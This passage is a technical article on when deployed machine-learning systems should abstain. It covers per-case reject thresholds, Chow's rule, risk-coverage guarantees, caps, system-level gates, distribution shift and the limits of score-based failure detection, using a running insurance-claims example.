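# When a deployed machine-learning system should decline to act: thresholds on single cases and switches for the whole system

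## When a learned system should decline to act

A machine-learning model normally returns an answer for every input, even when it is likely to be wrong. Abstention means declining to act, either on one case or altogether. Researchers use the term "selective prediction" for prediction by a system that may decline some cases, and "reject option" for the choice to decline. Abstention matters most where a mistake does far more harm than a delay, as in medical diagnosis, lending or driving.

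For example, an insurer might use a model to process 1,000 claims a day. For each claim, the model recommends paying or refusing and gives an uncertainty score. If the score is above a limit the insurer has set, called a per-item threshold, the system makes no decision and passes the claim to staff. On an ordinary day, the system decides 800 claims, 16 of them wrongly, and sends 200 to staff. Its coverage, the share of cases on which it acts, is 80%. Its selective risk, the error rate on those cases, is 16 out of 800, or 2%.

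Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, give general definitions of coverage and selective risk. Let f be the model and let g(x) equal 1 when the system accepts input x and 0 when it declines. Coverage is the expected value of g(X). Selective risk is the expected value of loss × g(X), divided by coverage. The 200 declined claims add nothing to the numerator or the denominator, so a selective risk of 2% gives no information about how those claims turn out.

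Suppose the model would have got 44 of the 200 declined claims wrong. If it had decided all 1,000 claims, it would have made 60 errors, or 6%. The threshold lowers the error rate only because ordering the claims by score separates those the model is more likely to get wrong (22% of the declined claims, against 2% of the rest). If the system had declined 200 claims at random, it would have avoided about 12 errors, and the error rate on the remaining 800 would still have been about 6%.

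Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how many cases a system must hand over. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI agent systems on 750 clinical-audit cases, with questions such as whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To meet a target of 76% for agent and human reviewer combined, GPT-5.4 needed human review on 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 29.6%. Presumably Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a more reliable sign of which answers were wrong.

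The insurer has two other tools. One is a cap, which lets the system act on the most uncertain cases but applies a fixed reduction to their weight. For example, the system might approve an uncertain claim but pay only half the money immediately. A cap works only when the size of the action can vary, as it can for payments and investments but not for most diagnoses.

The other tool is the system-level gate, a switch that stops or permits all of the model's actions at once. The insurer keeps a running error rate over past decisions whose true results it has since learned. If that rate passes 5%, the gate closes and the system decides no claims, even those for which the model's confidence is high. The model can keep predicting without acting (shadow operation), so the insurer can still score its predictions and judge when to reopen the gate.

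### Two questions, at two speeds

The threshold and the cap determine which cases to distrust today, and the gate determines whether to trust the model at all. In *When Alpha Breaks*, Sanderink (2026) similarly separates deciding which positions need caution from deciding whether to trade at all, for a model that ranks stocks.

A threshold is applied to a score computed from the individual claim, so the system can decline before any money moves. Its mistakes are small, and each affects only one claim. A needless decline takes some of an adjuster's time, and a missed one lets a single wrong decision through. A cap uses the same score, works just as quickly, and does less harm when wrong, since it only delays half of an honest claimant's money or pays half of a dishonest claim up front.

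The gate responds late because it depends on matured outcomes, which are true results that become known only after a delay the task imposes. If claimants have 60 days to appeal, and the insurer treats a decision as settled only after that, today's gate reflects decisions made two months ago. If the model's error rate on decided claims then jumps to 10% tomorrow, the system will make 80 errors a day instead of 16, and about 3,840 extra wrong decisions will go out before all the outcomes from the first bad day have matured. An unlucky run of results could also close the gate by mistake, which would idle a sound model and send 800 claims a day to someone else, though the model would have handled 98% of them correctly.

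The insurer could shorten the wait by having staff recheck a random sample of each day's decisions. Rechecking works only where a person can tell the right answer early. Nobody can check a forecast of a stock's return over the next 20 trading days until the 20 days are up.

### Where a declined case goes

Declining is safe only if what happens instead is safe. Ruggieri and Pugnana describe systems that give no output and systems that hand the case to another model or a human expert. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, adds collecting more data, and gives the example of a self-driving car that slows or stops in dense fog. The insurer might send the claim to an adjuster, apply a simple rule such as paying every claim under $200, request more documents, or do nothing. Doing nothing also has consequences, such as leaving a claimant with a burst pipe unpaid.

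If the model had handled every claim that day, it would have made 60 errors, getting 22% of the 200 declined claims wrong. If staff get 5% of the declined claims wrong, the total falls to 26 errors. If those claims are hard for people too and staff get 30% wrong, the total rises to 76, so the threshold has made things worse even though selective risk is still only 2%.

Estimates of this combined result often use people's past decisions, made without any AI, for the cases where the model declines. This assumes that a person who knows the model has declined will decide as if there were no model. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on 259 clinicians, who chose treatments for written cases of acute respiratory failure. The researchers used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction,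 along with a few correct ones, which is far better selection than a real uncertainty score could achieve. On the conditions in question, clinicians working alone chose correctly 62% of the time, compared with 50% for those who saw the model's wrong predictions and 55% for those who saw a notice that the model deferred to them.

The gap between 55% and 62% was not statistically significant, but clinicians missed more of the treatments that patients needed after a deferral (42%) than when working alone (31%). Unnecessary treatments stayed at about 40%. One possible reason is that some clinicians took the deferral as a hint that the condition was absent, although they had all ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this. The study was an online survey, and everyone did the unaided cases first, so tiredness may explain part of the change. Still, it is direct evidence against assuming that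 people make decisions equally well after a system defers to them as they do alone.

The people who handle declined cases can also be overloaded. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model work that competes for scarce human attention, such as insurance claims. In their formula, the average wait is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the team's capacity in use. If claims staff can clear 250 files a day and 200 arrive, ρ is 0.8 and the factor is 4. If the system declines 40 more claims a day, ρ rises to 0.96 and the factor to 24, so the average wait becomes six times as long, other things being equal. Bartolucci and Vivo also derive that reviewers who allocate their time sensibly will check fewer AI drafts, and check them less thoroughly, as the queue grows. This result comes from a model rather than from observing an office, but real reviewers plausibly face the same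 incentive.

Closing the gate creates much more work for staff than the threshold does. It sends them all 1,000 of a day's claims when they can clear only 250, so the backlog grows by 750 a day. The insurer therefore needs a different fallback for the gate, one that can handle a full day's claims, perhaps the older rule-based system that the model replaced.

A case can also fail to reach the fallback when a system has no separate score and limit, and relies on the model to pick "Other" from a menu of options. *Lost in the Fallback* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested small models built for such choices. One of them, Intern-Decision, correctly recognised the category of 329 out of 500 test questions. It answered 97.9% of those 329 correctly when the right category was on the menu, but only 23.1% when that category was removed and "Other" became the right choice. A model called Kev did much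 better on the same test, and Intern-Decision itself improved when the description of "Other" listed what the option covered. When Intern-Decision named the category and ordinary code handled the routing, the share of questions answered correctly under both menus rose from 21.0% to 65.8%. Systems should probably keep the decision to decline outside the model where they can.

### Noise, ignorance and change

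A model can be wrong about an insurance claim for different reasons. If two water damage claims have matching photographs, amounts and histories but only one is fraudulent, no model that reads only those files can tell them apart. The literature calls this irreducible noise aleatoric uncertainty. A model can also be wrong because it was trained on too few similar cases, as with a claim for a fire started by a scooter battery when the training data held only three such fires. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more examples would remove it.

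*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) similarly divides the reasons to decline. Ambiguity rejection covers regions where the model cannot recover the true relation between inputs and answer, and novelty rejection covers cases unlike anything in the training data. The two divisions do not match exactly, because ambiguity also arises when a model is too simple for its task, and that is a kind of ignorance.

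Whether uncertainty comes from noise or ignorance affects what to do next. An adjuster will do no better than the model by reading the same two water-damage files, but might by phoning the plumber. Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, argues that noise is a reason to reduce the stakes and ignorance is a reason to abstain. But the paper cites earlier work that found scores rarely separate the two cleanly in practice, especially when the inputs are changing.

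The world can also change after an insurer installs a sound model. After a storm, flood claims might go from 5% of the day's total to 40%, while a flood claim with given features is as likely to be valid as before. This is covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. Or a court might rule that standard policies cover mould, so that the same claims arrive in the same proportions but the right answer to some of them changes. This is concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. In the strict form, which *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) uses as its definition, the inputs do not change at all. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives the example of a new strain of an illness that changes what familiar symptoms mean, and notes that real changes often mix both kinds.

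Misdiagnosing a distribution shift wastes money. According to *What Changed?* (2026), concept shift calls for retraining, while covariate shift calls for reweighting the existing data or collecting more; retraining for covariate shift uses up labelled examples and can make the model's probabilities less accurate.

Comparing scores and alarms requires a measure that does not depend on where the limit is set. The usual one is AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. If two wrong decisions (the positive cases) have uncertainty scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right ones have 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one wrong and one right decision. The wrong decision has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. The same measure works for whole days, with bad days as the positive cases, but a score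 with an AUROC of 0.83 on claims may do no better than 0.5 on days.

### Can one level do the other's work?

The reject option is older than most of machine learning. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gives an optimum rule for rejecting cases in pattern recognition and shows how the error rate falls as the rejection rate rises. Hellman studied rejection for nearest-neighbour classifiers in the same year. Methods that monitor a model's errors over time for signs of change developed in a largely separate literature, on drift detection. Sanderink observes that existing frameworks for abstention still work one input at a time.

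After the court ruling on mould, claims look the same as they did the week before, so the model gives them the same scores, the threshold sends the same sort of claims to staff, and coverage stays at 80%. But selective risk has risen from 2% to 10%, which will be visible only in the matured outcomes. The scooter fires are the opposite case. Suppose 30 of them a day are among the 800 decided claims and the system gets 12 wrong. Total errors rise from 16 to 28, or 3.5%, which is under the gate's limit of 5%. The gate stays open, which is reasonable because the model is fine on the other 770. A good novelty score could have stopped those 30 claims on the first morning.

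Maintaining only one of these rules would be convenient. The insurer already computes 1,000 uncertainty scores a day, and closing the gate whenever their average is high would remove the 60-day wait. This would work only if scores on single cases can show that the whole model has failed. Alternatively, the insurer could drop the scores and trust the model on every claim as long as its recent error record is good. That would work only if a good overall record can show which cases are safe to decide.

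## Theory of thresholds on single cases

Before the insurer can use a per-item threshold, someone has to decide how much uncertainty should make the system decline. The oldest method compares how bad a mistake would be with how bad declining would be.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong decision has a loss of 1, a right one has a loss of 0, and declining has a loss of c whether or not the model's answer would have been right. If that answer has probability p of being right, acting has an expected loss of 1 − p. This is no greater than the loss from declining when 1 − p ≤ c, or equivalently when p ≥ 1 − c. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* presents the rule of acting only when this condition holds, which researchers call Chow's rule.

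If a wrong decision costs the insurer $500 and a staff review costs $50, then c = 0.1, and the system should decide only the claims it has at least a 90% chance of getting right. Declining a claim costs $50. Acting on it costs an average of $25 if the system has a 95% chance of being right, $50 at 90%, and $100 at 80%.

The cost of declining must include staff mistakes. If a review takes $25 of staff time and the reviewer gets 5% of these claims wrong, declining costs $25 + 5% × $500 = $50 per claim. If the reviewer gets 30% wrong, declining costs $175, c rises to 0.35, and the system should act whenever its answer has at least a 65% chance of being right. Once c passes 0.5, the system should never decline to choose between paying and refusing, because one of the two answers always has a probability of at least one half.

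Some mistakes also do more harm than others. Refusing a valid claim, for example, may do more harm than paying an invalid one. The general rule therefore replaces 1 − p with the expected loss of the best available answer, and the system declines when that loss exceeds the loss from declining.

Chow's rule is optimal only if the model's probabilities are accurate. Suppose the model assigns a 95% probability of being correct to its decisions on a group of claims, but only 80% of them are correct. The system will decide those claims at an average cost of $100 each, although declining to decide them would cost $50 each. If the model is overconfident about refusals but not about payments, a stricter threshold for refusals avoids some of this loss.

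In many applications, nobody can assign a sensible value to c. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot that disengages and hands control to the driver. One alternative is to fix a target for selective risk and accept as many cases as possible. Another is to fix coverage and minimise selective risk, which would suit an insurer with enough staff for 250 files a day. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that both lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's. The system acts when the expected loss is below a threshold and declines when it is above. When the expected loss equals the threshold, the system may have to decide at random, acting with some fixed probability.

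The threshold for a single case differs from the target, however. Suppose the insurer's score sorts claims into only two grades, 800 with a 2% error rate and 200 with a 22% rate, and the target is a selective risk of 3%. The 800 safer claims are below the target, so the best rule also decides about 21% of the riskier ones, chosen at random. That adds 42 claims and about 9 errors, for a total of 25 errors in 842 claims, or 3%. The system meets the 3% average while acting on some claims that it has a 22% chance of getting wrong. By Chow's rule, this is worthwhile only if declining is at least 0.22 times as bad as an error, more than double the insurer's figure of 0.1. Anyone who sets a target risk is therefore also setting how bad declining is relative to an error, probably without noticing.

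### The risk-coverage curve

As the insurer tightens the threshold, coverage falls, and selective risk falls too if the score orders the claims well. The risk-coverage curve, which El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) set out to characterise in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, plots selective risk against coverage. At 100% coverage the system acts on every claim and has its ordinary error rate of 6%. At the threshold from the opening example, the error rate is 2% and coverage is 80%. If the system declined claims at random, the curve would be flat at 6%.

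The other end of the curve is the largest coverage a system can have while making no errors. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied this case in an idealised setting where the labels contain no noise and one of the candidate models is exactly right. Their strategy keeps every candidate that fits the training data and acts only where all of them agree. Because the true model is among them, a unanimous answer must be correct. With a finite number of candidates, the share of cases declined is roughly inversely proportional to the number of training examples.

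With infinitely many candidates, the result can be much worse. For linear classifiers, El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a distribution of inputs on which any strategy that guarantees zero errors must decline every case. A very low error target can therefore eliminate nearly all coverage even without noise, and insurance claims are very noisy.

The curve depends on the confidence score as well as the model. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores for the same network on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. One was the network's highest output. The other measured how much the answer varied over many runs with random parts of the network disabled. At 60% coverage, the simple score gave an error rate of 10% and the more elaborate one gave more than 20%.

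### Choosing a threshold from held-out cases

The insurer can only estimate the true curve from past claims with known results. If it tries many thresholds on those claims and keeps the loosest one whose error rate is under the target, the error rate on new claims may still exceed the target. This method leaves no margin for chance, and searching over many thresholds tends to select one where errors happened to be scarce. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) tested the method on simulated data, with 200 held-out cases and a target of 5%. The system exceeded the target on new data in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were.

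Geifman and El-Yaniv add the missing margin. Their procedure takes a trained model, a confidence score, m labelled cases not used in training, a target risk, and a small number δ, the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. It then runs as follows.

1. Sort the held-out cases by confidence.
2. Put a trial threshold at the middle case. Count the cases it accepts (n) and the errors among them (k).
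3. Find the error rate b at which k or fewer errors in n cases would have a probability of only δ/s, where s is log₂ m rounded up. This b is an upper limit on the true selective risk.
4. If b is below the target, loosen the threshold by moving halfway towards the least confident cases still in play. If not, tighten it by moving halfway the other way.
5. Repeat until the procedure has tried s thresholds, which is 13 for 5,000 cases. Return the last threshold together with its limit b.

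The equation in step 3 is the binomial formula, Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ/s, with j running from 0 to k. Dividing δ by s gives each of the s tests an equal share of the permitted chance of failure.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on image classifiers with δ = 0.001. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network with about 93.5% accuracy was given a target error rate of 1%. It accepted 78.6% of new images and misclassified 0.92% of those. Coverage was much lower on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it was only 21% with a target of 2%. In all 38 combinations of task, network and target, the error rate on new images stayed under the target.

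The stated confidence of 99.9% is harder to accept. The printed rates for the 1% target on CIFAR-10 imply that the system accepted about 3,911 held-out images and misclassified 31 of them. The printed upper limit on the error rate is 0.99%. A system with a true error rate of 1% would make 31 or fewer errors in 3,911 cases about 11% of the time, so these counts cannot rule out a 1% error rate with close to 99.9% confidence. Solving the equation above gives a limit of about 1.5%. The results on new images remain valid, but they are weaker evidence than a correct 99.9% limit would have been.

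Dividing δ by the number of steps is also a problem, because the procedure uses the labels to pick each new threshold and so could have tested many more thresholds than the 13 it did. Later work is stricter. *ShiftGuard* (2026), on image classification, fixes the list of candidate thresholds before using any calibration label, and Zhou and Wang divide δ by the total number of candidates.

A strict limit is hard to meet when data are scarce. Zhou and Wang calculate that with 200 held-out cases, δ = 0.1 and a target of 10%, a threshold can pass the exact binomial limit only if it accepts at least 73 cases without error. A target of 5% requires 149. By the same formula, the insurer's 2% target would require 377, so 200 past claims could never be enough. Hoeffding's inequality, a cruder but popular limit, would require about 380 error-free cases for the 10% target and 1,520 for the 5% target,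 so with a small sample the choice of formula can determine whether the system acts at all.

All of these guarantees depend on the new cases resembling the held-out ones. Geifman and El-Yaniv assume that both are independent draws from the same distribution. Zhou and Wang assume exchangeability, a slightly weaker condition under which shuffling the old and new cases together makes no statistical difference. Even then, the guarantee covers only an average. The guarantee in *ShiftGuard* applies to a population rate, not to individual images or under arbitrary shifts in the data. A system with a valid 2% guarantee can still be wrong on 40% of scooter fires if scooter fires are rare enough.

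Zhou and Wang measured what happens when the assumption fails. They simulated six groups of cases that differed in how common and how detectable errors were. When all six groups appeared in both the held-out and the new data, the thresholds with tight limits exceeded their targets in at most 1% of trials, below the permitted 10%. When they chose the threshold on three groups and tested it on the other three, it exceeded the target in 9% to 30% of trials.

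In real recordings of factory machines, almost all the failures for one score came from a single type of machine, valves. At a very loose target of 40%, the threshold failed in 63% of the trials that had valves among the new machines and in none of the others. A possible remedy is to compute a threshold for each known group and use the strictest. In the simulation, this cut the failure rate to between 0% and 7%, but at a 10% target, coverage fell from 62% to 2%. It also gives no guarantee for a group not yet seen.

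Selection can make the selected cases differ from past cases. Suppose the insurer wants a second guarantee, covering only the claims the system accepts, that a range of payouts contains the correct amount. Accepted claims are easier than past claims in general, so a range that suits all past claims would be the wrong width. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) addresses this by applying the same selection rule to past and new cases. The order of the cases must not affect which ones the rule selects.

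### Why real systems fall short of the ideal

A perfect score would rank every correct decision above every wrong one. The insurer's model is right on 940 of 1,000 claims, so with a perfect score the system could decide 94% of claims without an error. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) uses this ideal as its benchmark. If a model has accuracy a on all cases, the best possible accuracy at coverage c is 1 when c is at most a, and a/c when c is higher. The paper calls the difference between this ideal and the actual accuracy the selective-classification gap. At 80% coverage the ideal is 100% and the insurer's system reaches 98%, so the gap is 2 percentage points.

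Rabanser and Papernot show that the gap is at most the sum of five terms:

- Noise in the accepted cases, which no model could predict from the inputs.
- Approximation error, where the model is too simple for the true pattern.
- Ranking error, where the score accepts the wrong cases. For the insurer, this is the accuracy lost by deciding these 800 claims and not the 800 on which the model is truly most likely to be right.
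- Statistical error from judging the system on a limited sample, which shrinks with the square root of the sample size.
- A remainder that covers imperfect training and changes in the data.

The terms do not divide the gap exactly, so the breakdown is more useful as a list of things to check. A larger model may both reduce approximation error and improve the ranking, and Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that this makes it hard to attribute the gap to one cause.

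The usual recalibration methods do not fix the ranking term, although people often use them for that purpose. Recalibration adjusts stated confidence to match how often the model is right, and the usual methods do so with a function that never reverses the order of two scores. Suppose the model is right on 90% of the claims for which it states 99%, and on 97% of those for which it states 95%. The function can lower both scores or make them equal, but it cannot move the second group above the first. If the insurer holds coverage at 80%, the system will accept the same claims as before and make the same errors. Some methods also make the ranking worse by giving many cases the same score, which leaves the choice among them to chance.

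Recalibration is still worth doing for anyone who uses Chow's rule. If the model is right only 80% of the time when it reports 95% confidence, recalibrating it stops the system from deciding claims that it should decline at c = 0.1. This moves the system to a better point on the same risk-coverage curve.

Temperature scaling, a common form of recalibration, divides a network's raw outputs by a constant before converting them into probabilities. With three or more possible answers, this can change which of two cases looks more certain. Suppose one case has probabilities of 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, and another has 0.69, 0.31 and almost zero. Dividing the raw outputs by 2 changes the top probabilities to about 0.55 and 0.60, so the second case now looks more certain.

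The effect seems to be small in practice. When Rabanser and Papernot tested three networks on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling made the confidence scores much more accurate but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks narrowed the gap the most, because averaging reorders the cases.

To test whether the ordering can improve, one can train a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. If it predicts them better than the first model's own confidence does, some ranking error can still be removed. Franc and colleagues show that, with enough data, a predictor of the model's loss recovers the correct ordering. Sanderink builds the stock-ranking model's uncertainty score this way, training a second model on the first one's past ranking errors.

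### Declining, capping and down-weighting

When the size of an action can vary, a system can cap it instead of declining to act. Sanderink's system does this by multiplying a stock's weight by 0.70 if the stock's uncertainty is at or above that day's 85th percentile. Continuous down-weighting reduces the action in every case according to the case's score, for example by scaling it in proportion to 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome.

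Continuous down-weighting by 1/σ ignores how much the system expects to gain. A standard way to include the gain is to choose the weight w that maximises wμ − w²σ²/2, where μ is the expected gain per unit, σ² is its variance, and the second term is a penalty for risk. Setting the derivative μ − wσ² to zero gives w = μ/σ².

If one investment has an expected gain of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, and another has an expected gain of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, weighting by gain over variance gives them 6/4 = 1.5 and 1/1 = 1, so the first gets more money. Weighting by inverse uncertainty gives them 1/2 = 0.5 and 1/1 = 1, so the second gets twice as much money, although its expected gain is a sixth as large.

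If the two outcomes are independent, the whole portfolio compares as follows.

| Weighting | Weights | Expected gain | Standard deviation | Gain per unit of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over variance | 1.5 and 1 | 10 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Equal | 1 and 1 | 7 | 2.24 | 3.13 |
| Inverse uncertainty | 0.5 and 1 | 4 | 1.41 | 2.83 |

In this example, ignoring uncertainty works better than weighting by its inverse. Weighting by 1/σ is correct only if expected gains rise in proportion to σ, and weighting by 1/σ² only if all expected gains are equal. In stock ranking, the positions with the strongest signals are often the most uncertain, so inverse weighting shrinks them most, as Sanderink found.

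A weakness of gain over variance is that the gain has to be estimated, and an estimate twice the true figure makes the position twice the right size. This matters most when the uncertainty comes from the model rather than from noise in the outcome. Sanderink points out that established sizing methods, from the Kelly formula for bets to volatility targeting, rely on a single estimate of variance and so treat all uncertainty as noise. If the training data contained nothing like a particular stock, the estimated gain may have the wrong sign, and dividing it by a larger variance shrinks the position without correcting its direction.

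A cap needs much less information. The score has to pick out the worst cases, but the order of the rest makes no difference, and the cap itself uses no estimate of gain. A cap also limits the damage from a poor score. If the flagged positions would lose 2 each on average, declining them saves 2 each and a cap that cuts them by 30% saves 0.6. If they would gain 2 each instead, the same amounts are forfeited. A cap is therefore a reasonable choice when nobody is sure whether the flagged cases are bad or merely risky. By the gain-over-variance formula, a 30% cut is right when the expected gain is unchanged but the true variance is about 43% higher than the original weight assumed. If the expected gain is negative, the right weight is zero, but the cap keeps 70% of the original weight.

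Sanderink's cap also depends on each day's own percentile, so it reduces positions in about 15% of the stocks however high the scores are that day. If the starting weights are equal, this lowers total exposure by 4.5%. An absolute limit would cut more on days when many scores are high, but would make the size of the portfolio harder to predict. The insurer faces the same choice. Its model can decline to decide the most uncertain 20% of claims, which keeps the workload for staff steady, or every claim above a fixed uncertainty score, which applies the same standard every day.

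### When the data change

After the storm, the insurer's guarantee can fail even if the model is as accurate on each claim as before. Suppose the model decides 800 claims a day, of which 40 are flood claims with a 10% error rate and 760 are other claims with an error rate of about 1.6%. It makes about 16 errors a day, or 2%. If flood claims then rise to 320 of the 800, the same error rates produce about 40 errors a day, or 5%.

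Chow's rule is still sound in this case. If a decision on a claim had a 90% chance of being right before the storm, it still does, and the costs have not changed, so the system should go on making it. But the insurer can no longer rely on its average error rate, because it measured that rate on a different mix of claims. Coverage may also change. If the storm brings many claims with high uncertainty scores, a fixed threshold will send far more work to staff just when they are busiest, and a guarantee on selective risk does not limit this increase.

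In practice, a model is also likely to become less accurate on unfamiliar inputs and worse at ranking them from easy to hard. Rabanser and Papernot blurred and otherwise corrupted the CIFAR-10 images, and separately tested a cancer detector on data from a different hospital system. As the corruption became more severe, the accepted cases were no longer reliably the easy ones, and accuracy on them fell further below the ideal for the same coverage.

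A confidence threshold misses some unfamiliar inputs, because a model can assign high confidence to a case unlike anything in its training data. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a separate filter that compares each case with the training data before the model makes a prediction. An insurer could add such a filter without retraining its existing model. Because the filter does not use the model's output, it is normally suited only to detecting unfamiliar cases, so it would supplement the confidence threshold.

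Strict concept shift, such as the court's ruling on mould, makes the probabilities used in Chow's rule wrong for some of the claims, and neither the filter nor the threshold responds to it. A threshold that adjusts to recent errors would tighten only after enough outcomes were known.

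## Theory of detecting that a whole model has failed

Suppose a new court ruling affects many more of the insurer's claims than the mould ruling did. The system still decides 800 claims a day, but it now gets 96 wrong instead of 16, so selective risk has risen from 2% to 12%. As with the mould ruling, the claims and their uncertainty scores look the same as before, so an analyst who charted the scores' average, maximum or spread would see nothing unusual.

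In *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, Sanderink proves a limit on how well any summary of the 1,000 scores can tell a good day from a bad one, so a more sophisticated summary would not help.

### A limit on what scores can show

A score-only detector uses the day's scores to determine whether to raise an alarm. Its balanced accuracy is the average of the percentage of bad days on which it raises an alarm and the percentage of good days on which it doesn't. A detector that raises an alarm on 40% of bad days and 30% of good days has a balanced accuracy of (40% + 70%)/2, or 55%, compared with 50% for guessing.

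The limit depends on how much the distribution of inputs has changed, as measured by total variation distance. A yes-or-no question about a whole day's claims, such as whether more than 72 of them concern floods, has some probability of a "yes" on a good day and may have a different one on a bad day. The total variation distance, d, is the largest difference between these two probabilities across all such questions. It is 0 if good and bad days have the same distribution of claims, and 1 if some question separates them perfectly.

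The theorem is that balanced accuracy is at most (1 + d)/2. The proof is short.

1. Let A be the set of score lists that make the detector raise an alarm. It does so with probability P₁(A) on a bad day and P₀(A) on a good day. Its balanced accuracy is ½[P₁(A) + 1 − P₀(A)], which equals ½[1 + P₁(A) − P₀(A)].
2. The scores are a fixed function of the claims. "Is today's score list in A?" is therefore also a yes-or-no question about today's claims.
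3. No question about the claims can produce a gap larger than d, so P₁(A) − P₀(A) is at most d.
4. Putting d into the formula from step 1 gives (1 + d)/2.

After the court ruling, d is 0, so the best possible balanced accuracy is 50%. The AUROC of any summary of the scores is also 0.5, because the summary has the same distribution on good and bad days. This would be true even for an insurer with a million claims a day.

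The proof would work for any other quantity the insurer computes from the claims, so the same limit applies to measures of change in the inputs and to disagreement between two fixed models. It also applies to a monitor that follows the scores over many days, if d measures how far the whole history of inputs has moved. The absence of an alarm from an input monitor is weak evidence that the model still works.

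When the inputs do change, the limit can be very loose. Suppose flood claims rise from 5% of the total to 10%, and claims arrive independently. A single claim reveals little, but the expected number of flood claims in a day rises from 50 to 100, and checking whether there are more than 72 nearly always shows correctly whether the rate has risen. So d is close to 1 and the limit is close to 100%. The model may still handle flood claims as well as any others, so detecting the change does not show that the model is failing. A change in the right answers can be very harmful even if it is invisible in the inputs.

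Sanderink also points out that d covers the inputs jointly. In a financial crisis, each stock's figures might stay within their usual distribution while the stocks begin to move together. Then d is above 0. A detector that looked at one stock at a time could not detect the change, but a summary such as the spread of the scores might.

The theorem assumes that the scoring function stays fixed. If the insurer retrains its score model every month on matured outcomes, the scores will start to change some time after the ruling. They will then carry information about the failure, but only because the model was retrained on those outcomes. The theorem also leaves out information from other sources. For example, someone in the legal department who reads the ruling could ask for the gate to be closed that afternoon, months before any statistical alarm.

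### Real and virtual drift

Researchers knew about the case d = 0 long before this theorem. In *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013) call concept shift "real drift" and a change in the inputs "virtual drift". Strict concept shift is therefore real drift without virtual drift. One of their examples of real drift is a person who reads property news to find a home, buys one, and then starts looking for a holiday house. The stream of articles is the same, but different articles are now relevant. Such a change is not visible in the inputs, so methods for handling it typically rely on feedback about the model's performance.

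Sanderink calls the core impossibility "folklore" and the mathematics elementary. Steps 1 and 3 of the proof amount to Le Cam's two-point lemma, a classical result about telling two distributions apart, and step 2 amounts to the data-processing inequality. The paper presents four additions as new: an analysis of correlated scores, a way to apply the bound when the score model is retrained, a test of the bound on images and stocks, and an alarm that uses early outcomes. The bound does not depend on the stock data, since anyone can check the four steps of its proof.

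Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023) prove in *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection* that an alarm built on errors does not reliably detect real drift. No method can detect real drift in every kind of data stream, even with plenty of data, whereas some methods can detect any change in the inputs. One reason an error-based alarm can fail is that a model's error rate and the relation it is meant to learn can change separately. After the storm in the earlier example, errors rose from 2% to 5% although each claim was as likely to be valid as before. Conversely, a ruling could make 8 of the insurer's wrong decisions right and 8 of its right ones wrong, leaving the number of errors at 16.

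The gate is meant to stop excessive errors, whatever their cause. It should respond to the storm if a 5% error rate is too high, and it can ignore a ruling that leaves the total error rate unchanged. The insurer needs to know the cause afterwards, when it chooses between retraining the model and reweighting its data.

### Why averaging scores helps so little

When the inputs do change, a shift in the average score may give some information about whether the model still works. Averaging many scores normally removes most of the noise because random highs and lows cancel, but they cancel much less if the scores share causes. A week of heavy rain can raise the uncertainty of hundreds of claims at once, and market-wide movements affect most stocks.

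Let each of N scores have standard deviation s, and let r be the average correlation between pairs of scores. The variance of their sum is Ns² + N(N − 1)rs², where the second term comes from the pairs. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

variance = s²[1/N + (1 − 1/N)r].

The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second approaches rs². The table shows the effect of a correlation of 0.2. Its last column gives the effective sample size, the number of independent scores whose average would be equally noisy.

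| Number of scores | Standard deviation of the average, r = 0 | Standard deviation of the average, r = 0.2 | Effective sample size, r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100s | 0.456s | 4.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.010s | 0.447s | 5.0 |

With a correlation of 0.2, the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/0.2 = 5. Collecting a hundred times as many scores reduces the noise by only about 2%.

Sanderink combines this with a limit on the signal. If scores lie between 0 and B, and the distribution of any single input moves by at most η in total variation distance, the average score moves by at most Bη. If B is 1, η is 0.05 and s is 0.2, the average moves by at most 0.05. With 10,000 independent scores, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 0.002, so a movement of 0.05 would be easy to detect. If the scores have a correlation of 0.2 with one another, the standard deviation is 0.089, and if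 the noise is roughly normal, the average separates good days from bad with an AUROC of at most about 0.65.

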